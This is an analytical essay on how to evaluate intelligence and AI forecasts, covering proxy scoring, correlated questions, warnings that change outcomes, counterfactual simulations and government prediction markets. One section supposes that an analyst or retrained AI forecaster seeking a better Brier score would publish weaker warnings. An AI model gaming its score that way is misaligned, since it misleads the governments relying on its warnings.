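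Private information is the most serious of their concerns for intelligence work. A forecaster who has read something the other group hasn't seen scores better by ignoring it. They propose using large groups. If each of fifty people has a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. This doesn't work for secrets, because nobody in the other group can find an intercepted phone call by searching harder. A panel that scores classified assessments therefore needs the same access as their authors.

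In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking 1,284 online participants to forecast ten figures for 30 June, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't count.

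| What the prizes rewarded | Median error, main measure | Median error, second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Errors are on a standardised scale, where lower is better. On the main measure, which used each person's middle estimate, rewarding people for matching a panel worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. On the second, which used their whole range of estimates, it worked slightly worse. This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but weaker evidence that the answers can be trusted when the outcome will never be known, since every question concerned a figure that would be public in less than four weeks. There were many forecasters but only ten questions, all of which resolved on the same day.

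Proxy scoring uses a panel to grade forecasts rather than to reward people. The evaluator puts the panel's probability into the Brier formula in place of the outcome. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that the resulting score reflects accuracy only if the panel's probability is unbiased. Evaluators usually use the crowd's average, moved further from 50 per cent, much as Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian forecasts.

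A biased panel can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose the true chance of a coup is 60 per cent and the panel estimates 30. A system that forecasts 60 gets a proxy score of 0.09, and one that copies the panel gets a perfect 0. Scored against real outcomes over many such questions, the first would average 0.24 and the second 0.33. Proxy scoring is therefore least reliable when an assessment is right and everyone else is wrong, which is when the assessment would be most valuable to a government.

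*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* applies the method to AI, scoring each model against an adjusted average of other models' forecasts. It reports that these scores correlate strongly with scores calculated after the events, so the method is useful for identifying poor models quickly. But a strong correlation doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share, because a shared bias barely changes their order. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, all three models tended to overstate the chances of events in the middle of the range. A panel of only those models would have given a fourth model a worse score for avoiding this mistake, so at least some of the panel should be people.

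### What changes when one system answers everything

An AI system can answer more questions in a day than an analyst answers in a career. If the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated were independent, they would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.015 in Brier score between two systems. For routine subjects, the number of answers an evaluator can collect is therefore no longer the main limit.

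But only about 375 of those questions concerned security or diplomacy. If they had come from twenty crises, with the correlation of 0.3 used above, they would have counted as about 59 independent questions. Asking each question many times doesn't solve this problem. In one of Miller's examples, with right-or-wrong answers, repeated runs could remove at most two-thirds of the variance in the average score, because the rest comes from which questions were in the test.

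Correlated questions can also put the wrong system at the top of a ranking. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine systems that in September 2024 forecast American political and economic events for the following year. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a system should allow for both results. One that instead assumes a winner and answers every question accordingly has roughly even chances of an excellent score and a dreadful one. If an agency tests twenty systems and some of them bet on each candidate, one that bet on the winner will probably come first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event decides every result. The agency then has to wait for those periods to pass or rely on backtests.

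Rare crises give an evaluator few outcomes to test forecasts against, however many questions a system can answer. Suppose a system gives each of 100 countries a 1 per cent chance of war in the coming year, and the true figure is 3 per cent. If the wars are independent and the evaluator wants to wrongly fault fewer than one sound system in twenty, they can fault this one only if at least four wars occur. The chance of that is only 35 per cent, so a system that understates the danger threefold will usually go undetected. Running a thousand more copies of the system would not help, because they would all be forecasting the same year.

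Averaging rare events with ordinary ones can hide a forecaster's skill at predicting the rare ones. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test with fifty questions that are close to coin flips and fifty about events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 and looks better. An agency that buys a system mainly to warn of wars should therefore report its score on rare events separately, even if there are too few of them to prove much.

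Each new model version also starts with no record. To detect a gap of 0.05 with questions that come in groups of ten, correlated as before, an evaluator needs about 466 questions from about 47 separate crises. That many crises may not occur before the supplier replaces the model. A better score for the new version may also partly reflect a later training cutoff, because training on more recent news makes the task easier.

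The evaluator may still be able to use the old version's record after running both versions on the same open questions for a few weeks. If their answers usually differ by about 5 percentage points, the standard deviation of the difference in their scores is at most about 0.05, and 49 independent questions are enough to detect a gap of 0.02. If no gap appears, the old record is a reasonable guide to the new model. On subjects where the two often differ by 20 points or more, the evaluator has to build a new record.

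## When acting on an assessment changes the outcome

All of these calculations assume that a forecast has no effect on the event. That is true of weather forecasts, but strategic assessments go to people who may be able to change what happens, and governments pay for them partly for that reason.

Suppose an analyst gives Northland a 70 per cent chance of invading Eastmark within a year. Eastmark's ally believes her and sends troops, and Northland does not invade. Her warning was self-negating, meaning it prevented the event it described, and it goes into the record as a false alarm.

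### What a successful warning does to the score

Say the analyst issues 100 such warnings about different countries, all at 70 per cent, and is perfectly calibrated about what will happen if nobody responds. If nobody does, about 70 of the events happen and her expected Brier score is 0.21. Now suppose that governments respond to every warning and that each response halves the risk. About 35 of the events happen, and her expected score becomes:

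0.35 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.65 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.35

That is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by always saying 50 per cent, although she made no error. She would count as badly overconfident in the audits described in the last few sections.

Another analyst could earn the same record by exaggerating. If the true risk is 35 per cent but he says 70, and the responses achieve nothing, 35 of his 100 events also happen. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that analysts have a reason to exaggerate warnings, because they want policymakers' attention, and that readers may have to discount the warnings as a result. They hope that measuring accuracy would show by how much. But measuring accuracy could do harm when warnings prompt action that lowers the risk. A minister who finds that 70 per cent warnings come true 35 per cent of the time may treat the next one as 35 per cent and do nothing, which would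 leave the risk at 70 per cent if the warning was accurate.

The official who prevented the event may also be the least likely to credit the analyst. Smith complained that senior readers ignore qualifications and call an estimate completely wrong if something it called "probable" doesn't happen. He imagined an event that had a real 60 per cent chance of happening until the estimate prompted American policy that prevented it. He wrote that such an estimate was "100 percent right", then added, "or was it?"

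### Brazil and India

This problem came up in the validity studies of the 1950s. A March 1955 estimate suggested that Brazil's politics would move further to the left. When reviewers checked it in January 1957, Brazil had so far kept to a moderate course. They attributed this partly to the army's influence on the government and partly to an American decision to give Brazil substantial economic aid.

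The reviewers may have been right, but to call the estimate self-negating, an evaluator would need to show that Brazil was likely to move left, that Washington gave the aid because of the estimate, and that the aid changed Brazil's course. The reviewers asserted only the last of these, and they also named the army as a cause.

The 1961 review of ten years of estimates on India said that some predictions may have been good when the analysts made them, but that American policy changed sharply after an estimate, "or perhaps even because of" it, and so the predicted events did not occur. If the policy changed for other reasons, the estimate did not prevent the events, and the analysts had failed to foresee a decision by their own government. The agencies were also reviewing their own work. Any failed warning can be excused by claiming that it changed policy, so an evaluator should ask for evidence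 each time.

### Warnings that help to cause the event

A warning can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the true chance that Northland will invade is 20 per cent, but an analyst in Eastmark says 70. Eastmark calls up its reservists, Northland's generals think they are about to be attacked, and the chance of an invasion rises to 70 per cent. Over many such cases the analyst would look perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. If nobody had reacted to her warnings, she would have scored 0.41. Nobody could tell from her score that her estimates were originally 50 percentage points too high, or that they helped to cause some of the wars.

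The missile gap of the late 1950s may be a partial example. American estimates greatly overstated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. Helene Boatner, who ran the CIA's product evaluation staff, argued in 1984 that the resulting controversy led to a major American arms build-up, and that the Soviet Union responded by speeding up and expanding programmes it had already begun.

If Boatner is right, the inflated estimates helped to cause the Soviet build-up that analysts then missed in the mid-1960s, though the build-up came too late to make the 1961 figures correct. But Boatner wrote only that intelligence judgments "may well have had a major impact", and the Soviet programmes were already under way. Nobody can say how many missiles Moscow would have built if the Americans had counted correctly.

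### The warnings about Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American and British governments published intelligence that they would normally have kept secret, partly to deter the attack. On 22 January the British Foreign Office accused Moscow of planning to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

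The warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 were right, and the agencies deserved the credit they got, but they got it because the attempt to deter the invasion failed. In late January President Zelensky had complained that talk of war was causing panic, and 16 February, which newspapers had widely reported as the date of the attack, passed without one. If Putin had called off the invasion that week because the West was ready for it, many people would have remembered the warnings as hysteria, even though the evidence and reasoning behind them would have been the same.

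American officials had also feared that Kyiv would fall within days, and it held out. Western weapons and intelligence helped the Ukrainians, so the agencies could have blamed this error on policy feedback. But Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. Both explanations may be partly true, and a Brier score can't show how much each contributed to the error.

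### Predictions that change what they predict

In machine learning, a prediction is called performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. A traffic app's forecast is performative if it sends so many drivers down an empty road that the road fills up.

To apply the idea to a warning, let p be the probability that the analyst publishes and q(p) the chance of the event once people have responded to p. Her expected Brier score is then:

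(p − q(p))² + q(p) × (1 − q(p))

In an ordinary forecast, the probability q of the event doesn't depend on the analyst's forecast p, and she does best by stating q. Here q changes with p. Suppose the risk starts at 70 per cent, and every 10 points in her forecast lead Eastmark's ally to send enough troops to cut it by 5 points. Then q(p) = 0.7 − 0.5p. If she publishes 70 per cent, the risk falls to 35 per cent. If she publishes 47 per cent, the risk falls to about 47 per cent, so her forecast is correct after the ally has reacted to it.

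An analyst who only wanted a good score would therefore publish 47 per cent instead of 70. Her expected score would improve from 0.35 to 0.25, but the ally would send fewer troops, and the chance of an invasion would rise from 35 to 47 per cent. An agency that promotes analysts on their unadjusted Brier scores rewards them for weakening their warnings.

Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose the risk is 70 per cent without the ally's troops and 35 per cent with them, and the ally sends troops only when the forecast is 50 per cent or higher. A forecast of 50 or more then lowers the risk to 35, and a lower forecast leaves it at 70.

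This matters for an AI system whose supplier keeps retraining it on what happened. Suppose the system forecasts a 70 per cent chance of an event in situations like this one, governments respond, and the event happens 35 per cent of the time. After retraining, it forecasts 35 per cent. Governments now do less, and the event happens 52.5 per cent of the time, so the next forecast is 52.5, followed by 44 and 48, and the forecasts settle near 47. If governments respond only to forecasts of 50 or more, the forecasts keep alternating between 70 and 35, and half the time the system reassures governments when they need a warning. Real training is much less tidy, but a model that learns from past outcomes also learns the effects of past responses, unless someone has recorded those responses.

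### Stating what the forecast assumes

The simplest remedy is for the analyst to write two forecasts, such as "70 per cent if the ally does nothing, 35 per cent if it sends a brigade". If the ally sends the brigade, the evaluator scores the 35 per cent forecast, and the analyst's expected score is 0.23 instead of 0.35.

Two forecasts are also more useful to the minister. A 1980 report on the national estimates observed that most policymakers already have an objective and want to know what would make it more likely. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, by fp21, a group that wants American foreign policy to rely more on evidence, argues that if/then forecasts would make policymakers set goals definite enough that failure would be visible.

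Conditional forecasts have a serious weakness, though, because events test only one of the two. An analyst who had written 95 and 35 would get the same score as one who had written 70 and 35, despite greatly exaggerating the danger of doing nothing. And if a conditional warning about the government's own plans persuades ministers, it goes untested, as with the basing agreement in the Northland paper, so the evaluator mostly scores warnings that ministers didn't believe.

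Conditional assessments also need careful wording. "If the ally sends a brigade" could mean "if we learn that the ally has sent one". The ally may send troops only when it has secret evidence of a coming attack, so news of the brigade could justify a higher estimate of the chance of war even though the brigade makes war less likely. A minister deciding whether to send the brigade needs to know what effect it would have. Prediction markets that are conditional on a policy have the same problem.

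### Keeping a record of the response

In the Brazilian and Indian cases, nobody seems to have recorded at the time whether the estimate had influenced the policy. An agency that logs its key judgments could easily add what the government did and when, and whether the officials responsible had read the assessment. The log will have gaps, because officials rarely act for a single reason and some of what they do is secret even from their own analysts, but it is still better than asking people to remember six years later.

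The evaluator should also decide, before the outcome is known, how large a response must be to put a forecast in a separate group. The threshold probably belongs somewhere between a diplomatic protest and a troop deployment. Without one, an analyst could excuse every failed warning by pointing to a minor response, such as an embassy telegram. The evaluator can report the score with and without the warnings that led to a large response.

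Claims about the steps towards an event are easier to check than a forecast of the event. In December 2021 American officials said that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. Satellite images could show the troops gathering, whatever Putin decided later. If he had backed down, the evaluator could still have credited the agencies with that part of the warning. The claim that he intended to invade would have been harder to settle without documents or defectors. A warning can also change the preparations, since a government that learns what its enemy has seen may hide the rest. Correct claims about troops don't prove that the 70 per cent estimate was right, because an army may mass at a border as a bluff.

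### Warnings that nobody acted on

An evaluator could also compare the warnings that led to action with those that did not. If the predicted events followed 70 per cent of the ignored warnings and 35 per cent of those acted on, these figures would not be enough to show that the analyst was well calibrated or that the responses worked.

But governments do not choose at random which warnings to act on. Suppose an analyst gives 100 warnings at 70 per cent. In half of them the true risk is 90 per cent and in the other half it is 50, but she can't tell which are which. The minister has other sources and acts on the more dangerous half, which cuts the risk there from 90 to 45:

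| | Risk if nobody acts | What the minister does | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous half | 90% | responds | 45% |
| Less dangerous half | 50% | nothing | 50% |

The responses halved the risk, but the comparison suggests that they reduced it by only five percentage points. The analyst was right on average across the 100 cases, but she looks overconfident by 20 points if judged only on the ignored warnings.

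An analyst's calibration is easier to judge from events that her government could hardly have affected. This may be an advantage of the Canadian audit. Ottawa usually had little power over coups and elections in the Middle East and Africa, so policy responses to the division's forecasts probably distorted its scores less than they would distort those of an American office writing about the same countries. However, an analyst who forecasts such coups well may still be poor at forecasting how Moscow will react to her own government.

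### Replaying history in a simulator

The remaining remedy is to estimate what would have happened without the response. An evaluator could ask a panel of experts, but people who know that no invasion occurred will tend to think there was never much danger of one. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* cites earlier work warning that such estimates often rest on speculative assumptions, which are weakest for extreme changes. For example, an estimate of what would have happened with one fewer brigade is more believable than one that assumes the alliance never existed.

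IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a programme, launched in 2017, to test methods of forecasting what would have happened in different circumstances. Intelligence agencies rely on such judgments whenever they review a failure and conclude that analysts would have avoided it by, say, double-checking their assumptions. IARPA noted that there was little evidence that the lessons from these reviews were usually right.

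Nobody can rerun the real world to see what a different decision would have led to, so the programme used simulations. According to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, hundreds of people predicted outcomes in these complex simulations. Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* reports that they included a pandemic simulator and the computer game Civilization V. The researchers could change a decision, run the simulation again and compare the result with people's predictions.

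Several teams took part. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered with some of their superforecasters, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. Charles River Analytics, a research company, developed RAMPAGE, a method meant to help analysts think of more ways events could have gone.

IARPA says that FOCUS made analysts better at learning lessons from the past. IARPA's summary gives no figure for how much more accurate they became and doesn't identify which method worked best, so an evaluator can borrow the design of FOCUS with more confidence than they can accept the claim that it succeeded.

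*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used a similar design to test AI systems on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. A model reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecasts later turns. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run on, which gives them a true answer to a "what if" question.

Lee and colleagues tried two changes, making one civilisation a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. All nine models in the main comparison got closer to the changed world's outcomes when they knew about the change, with average gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. But in a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.169 on ordinary forecasts and 0.360 when told that the civilisation had become a republic. It scored 0.165 with an "if" clause that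 changed nothing, so the wording alone did not cause the rise. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself. The result is also a reason for caution about policy advice from such a model, because always forecasting 50 per cent would score 0.25. Some of the rise may have come from the changed game being harder to forecast.

The researchers call these tests demonstrations, and the rest of their results also suggest some caution. On 4,655 yes-or-no questions without any changes, the nine models scored between 0.220 and 0.313, so even the best did only a little better than answering 50 per cent to every question. Models that did well in the game tended to do well on ForecastBench's real-world questions, but the rank correlation was only 0.43. The game's other civilisations follow fixed rules and don't learn, whereas a real government reads its enemy's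 warnings and adapts. To study self-negating warnings, researchers would need players who can read the forecast and act on it. They could then run one copy of the world where the players receive the warning and another where they don't.

Lee and colleagues also suggest running each world many times with different random events. An evaluator could then compare a 70 per cent forecast with how often the event happened across the runs, instead of with a single outcome.

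### One system advising many governments

If many governments consult the same AI system, or several similar ones, a single judgment could affect events more widely than any analyst's. Suppose two allies' copies of a system both warn that an event is 70 per cent likely, and each ally's response halves the risk. The event then happens 17.5 per cent of the time, and the system's expected Brier score is 0.42. The system's score therefore gets worse as it persuades more governments to act in time.

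The system could also help to cause a war. If Eastmark's copy predicts that Northland is likely to attack, and Northland's copy predicts that Eastmark is likely to call up its reservists, both may mobilise and make the predictions come true. In the past, a mistaken analyst usually misled one government, and analysts in other capitals might have disagreed. This is conjecture, but agencies should try to find out which other governments use the same model.

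AI also allows a new kind of control. An evaluator can ask a system thousands of questions and seal the answers, so that nobody who could act on them sees them until the events are over. This was never very practical with human analysts, because their time is expensive and they talk to their colleagues.

For routine warnings, an agency could pick at random which to deliver and which to seal. The choice would then not depend on the danger, which avoids the problem in the table above. If delivering a warning cuts the chance of the event from 70 per cent to 35 per cent, about 28 independent warnings in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If it cuts the chance only to 60 per cent, the agency would need about 350 in each group.

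No agency could seal a warning of war for the sake of an experiment. It would have to deliver every such warning and rely on conditional forecasts and the log of responses. The warnings it could safely seal, such as those about a trade dispute or the recall of an ambassador, are also the ones governments act on least, so sealing them would teach us little about how a war warning changes events.

Sealing a forecast removes only that forecast's influence. The government may still respond to the danger because its own analysts saw it, or because another ministry asked the same model the same question. Before using a sealed forecast as a control, the evaluator should check whether anyone acted on the same warning from another source.

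## Prediction markets inside government

A sealed forecast influences nobody until the evaluator opens it, whereas everyone with access to a prediction market can see its current forecast, which changes as people trade. An evaluator can therefore compare the probability in an assessment, say 70 per cent, with the market's figure on the same day, long before anyone knows the outcome. The Pentagon planned a public market on the Middle East in 2003, and from 2010 the intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network.

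### How trades become a probability

In the simplest kind of market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the contract on Northland's exercise costs 60 cents. Someone who thinks the exercise has a 70 per cent chance expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent sells and pushes it down. The price settles where the two sides balance, and observers read 60 cents as roughly a 60 per cent chance.

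This needs a seller for every buyer, and on an obscure question nobody may turn up. Many markets therefore use an automated market maker, a formula that always offers to trade. The usual one is the logarithmic market scoring rule:

price = e^(q/b) / (1 + e^(q/b))

Here q is the number of "yes" contracts that traders have bought minus the number of "no" contracts, and b is a constant that the operator chooses. Suppose b is 100 and the price is 50 per cent. A trader who thinks the event has a 60 per cent chance can buy about 40 contracts for 22 points, which moves the price to 60. She gains 18 points if the event happens and loses 22 if it doesn't, so by her own estimate she gains 2 on average. If she kept buying until the price reached 70, she would expect a small loss. She therefore expects to do best by moving the price to her own estimate and stopping there. The operator covers any net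 gain by the traders, up to 69 points on this question.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Markets with this formula were more accurate than markets where traders had to find someone to trade with, and the advantage was largest on questions with few traders.

The classified market also used points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. An official who could win dollars on a coup might be able to influence whether it happened. Points may reduce accuracy somewhat, since people have less reason to look hard for information, but the evidence on this is inconclusive. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) lists three comparisons of real and play money. Two, both on sport, found no clear difference. The third found them comparable on sport but real money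 better on other subjects.

### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund research on prediction markets. These markets had already outperformed existing institutions at forecasting elections, the weather and printer sales. Net Exchange, one of the two companies that won contracts, called its project the Policy Analysis Market. *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, by Hanson, an economist on the team, describes the plans for the project and how it ended.

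The market would have covered Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement in each country for each quarter. Other contracts would have covered world trade, American military casualties, and Western deaths and injuries from terrorism, for a total of about a hundred basic markets. The team had wanted to cover the whole world but kept to one region because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price for judging how much instability had occurred in each country.

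The most ambitious part was the combinations. Traders would have been able to bet on how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, how that would affect the neighbours, and what it would all do to oil prices. An example from the project's website, which Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, reproduces, shows how prices answer an "if" question:

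| | Iraqi regime survives a month of war | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Dividing $0.30 by $0.50 gives a 60 per cent chance that the Jordanian monarchy falls if the Iraqi regime survives. The same calculation in the other column gives 10 per cent. Like other conditional forecasts, these figures don't show whether the regime's survival would cause the monarchy to fall.

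Getting anyone to trade such combinations was hard. In an early trial, a dozen students trading with real money made only about a dozen trades in several days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tried a market maker that could price combinations. In the laboratory, six traders using it set 255 separate prices in five minutes, and it was the most accurate of the designs they compared. The market maker needed a subsidy, and the team had budgeted $50,000 for it, so they limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

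On 28 July 2003, two senators complained that the Pentagon was planning to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. The next morning the defence secretary announced the project's cancellation. Hanson calls the charge false, and says that nobody from Congress asked in the meantime whether it was true or whether the team could drop the offending parts. But the project had invited the charge, because its website showed, faintly in the background of a sample screen, contracts on the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. That May, DARPA had also described the wider programme to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel.

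The market might have been cancelled anyway, because the Senate had already voted to cut all funding for the office that housed it, over privacy concerns about another project. Trading was weeks away. Hanson remembers a plan to start on 1 September with a hundred testers, each given $100, while Looney reports a planned start on 1 October with up to 1,000 traders.

### The objections

Critics called the market ghoulish and accused the government of running a betting parlour on death. Hanson replied that the market would have had no contracts on particular attacks, but people could still have made money by correctly forecasting how many American soldiers would die. Whether that is worse than paying an analyst a salary to forecast the same number is a matter of taste.

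The other objections are easier to test. One was that somebody could spread rumours or trade at a loss to distort the price. The Net Exchange team began experiments on this at the outset. In one that Hanson later published with two colleagues, the researchers paid some traders to push the price up, but the price was no less accurate because the other traders allowed for the manipulation. This result is less reassuring for a small market in which one trader works for a foreign government than for a laboratory where everyone knows that manipulators may be present.

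Traders can also mislead each other unintentionally. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the share price of Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part, fell furthest, months before an official panel identified the cause. After the Columbia disaster in 2003, shares in the company that owned Thiokol fell by almost the same percentage, but suspicion soon turned to foam insulation on a fuel tank that Lockheed Martin had made. Looney cites both cases and thinks DARPA put too much faith in the theory that prices quickly reflect all available information. He expected the market to work best on general economic and political questions and worst on the threats that matter most to national security.

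Critics also pointed out that governments would act on the prices. If the price of a contract on the assassination of a friendly leader rose sharply, officials would double his guards and the price would fall. Traders would foresee this, so the price might never rise. Looney dismisses the argument as a straw man, because the Pentagon was unlikely to offer such a contract. But a contract on whether Northland will invade Eastmark has the same problem. Only a conditional contract, such as one on whether Northland will invade if the ally sends no troops, avoids it.

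The objection that has held up best is that people would profit from secrets or violence. Looney replied that the betting limit, which he puts at $100, was too low to tempt terrorists. Even at a price of 10 cents, a $100 stake could win no more than $900. He also argued that terrorists could already bet on their own attacks through oil futures or airline shares, and that a prediction market would at least make the information in such trades easier for officials to see.

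Commercial markets have since allowed much larger bets, and suspicion has fallen more on insiders than on terrorists. In February 2026 Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on military operations on Polymarket, a commercial prediction market. Israeli media linked the case to bets on the timing of Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025. In January 2026 the press reported that a recently opened Polymarket account had bet a little over $30,000 that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela by the end of the month. The account made about $400,000 when American forces seized him on 3 January, and the timing raised suspicions of inside knowledge.

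The danger in both cases was that somebody would profit from a secret by betting on it. Neither case appears to involve anyone starting an operation to win a bet, which critics in 2003 feared most. A $100 limit would have removed most of the profit, but a sudden price rise can still warn the target. The cases also weaken Looney's argument that a market reveals hidden information. An insider who wants a large profit buys quietly while the price is low, so officials watching the price may learn little until it is too late.

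### The market on the classified network

Looney suggested an internal version of the market, open only to government analysts and perhaps a few chosen outsiders. Hanson's team had also considered trading inside government, but they foresaw legal problems with moving money between agencies and found no single agency keen to take part. Trading with points instead of money solves the legal problem.

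In 2010 IARPA and the office in charge of analytic standards under the director of national intelligence opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, estimate that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on it. That averages about 44 each, but only several hundred people traded often. The questions were narrow and had deadlines, such as one about a lethal clash between two armed groups.

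Analysts hardly used the results. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market over its lifetime. It also never had a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job. The funding expired in 2020.

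Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or IARPA's forecasting tournament, and coded their explanations for why so few people used the forecasts:

| Explanation | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use them, and no office was responsible | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
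| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| People did not trust a method they could not see into | 8% |

One official thought middle managers feared a system that would "create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another said few high-stakes decisions depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. A former analyst had assumed the market was for people without enough to do.

The sample leans towards people with ties to forecasting projects, and the causes they believed in may not be the real ones. Still, strikingly few complained about the technology. An agency could build a better platform and still have nobody responsible for showing the market price to a minister.

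Sixty per cent of the interviewees said analysts should have to cite the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. One opponent warned that analysts would treat the rule as a formality. The supporters seem to have the better case, because an analyst whose forecast is 70 per cent when the market's is 30 would at least have to write down a reason, which the evaluator could check later.

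### What came next

The American and British programmes that followed mostly asked people for probabilities directly. In 2022 Georgetown University's public forecasting site, Foretell, became part of INFER, a programme run by a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the government. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of nearly $8 million over two years for two platforms. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes separate sites for people inside and outside government, and the organisers hoped to expand to classified networks.

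RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took over the programme in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The programme has since closed. RAND keeps an archive of 298 scored questions, with about 201,000 forecasts from 3,433 forecasters, which is slightly more forecasts than the classified market collected.

According to Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the National Intelligence Council also announced a crowd-forecasting pilot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a similar scheme, with a government-funded research centre running the platform and officials helping to choose the questions. That would address the lack of an owner more directly than a better website would.

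Britain's version, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020 under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for analytic standards. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that in its first year 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, using only public information. About 200 took part regularly, and 30 to 40 questions were open at a time. By early 2023, Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters.

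Perry World House holds the programme up as a success, mainly because a government adopted crowd forecasting and kept it going. That does not show that its forecasts were accurate. INFER (2023) announced in February 2023 that the two programmes would post identical questions on subjects such as biofuels and artificial intelligence and compare the answers. Where the two separate crowds disagree, an evaluator has reason to examine the question more closely.

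### The market against the reports

Stastny and Lehner compared the classified market's prices with the probabilities that their five readers had inferred from the intelligence reports, using the price on the day each reader answered. The market's prices were closer to the truth by about 11 percentage points on average.

The market also had more recent information, because the questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. Stastny and Lehner checked whether this explained the market's lead. The lead did not grow with the delay, and it remained when readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for later news. Their check seems fair, although it can't rule out that traders knew things the readers didn't.

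Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated. The market gave 15 events a 60 to 80 per cent chance, and only four happened. Of the 24 events the reports put in that range, eight happened.

Mandel looked at figures that the original paper had left out. The five readers had also given their own forecasts, before and after reading each report:

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
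|---|---|
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Market price | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Implied by the report, adjusted for later news | 0.238 |
| Implied by the report | 0.252 |

The readers worked alone, yet they matched the market before opening the report and did slightly better than it afterwards. The evidence that they did better is weak. Mandel's test gives a probability of 0.087 that a gap at least this large would appear by chance, and the true figure is probably higher because the test treats 258 answers to 99 questions as independent. One reader scored 0.145 and another 0.362, so a different five readers could have done worse than the market.

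Mandel concludes that the study cannot show whether the market beat traditional analysis. The traders chose their questions, updated their forecasts when they liked and got clear feedback, while the analysts who wrote the reports had assigned subjects, a deadline and managers to satisfy. He proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, and changing one condition at a time.

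The readers' scores also suggest that the reports were more useful than their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved her own estimate away from the report's forecast after reading it, and in 32 of those her estimate became more accurate. Scoring only the reports' probabilities would have missed what these readers got from the accompanying evidence and reasoning.

### The claim about superforecasters and secrets

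The claim that amateurs beat professional spies comes from the best-known comparison, by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues. They compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project, a team of mostly volunteer forecasters that won IARPA's tournament. On 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's best method had an error score about 35 per cent lower than the market's, at roughly 0.15 against 0.23.

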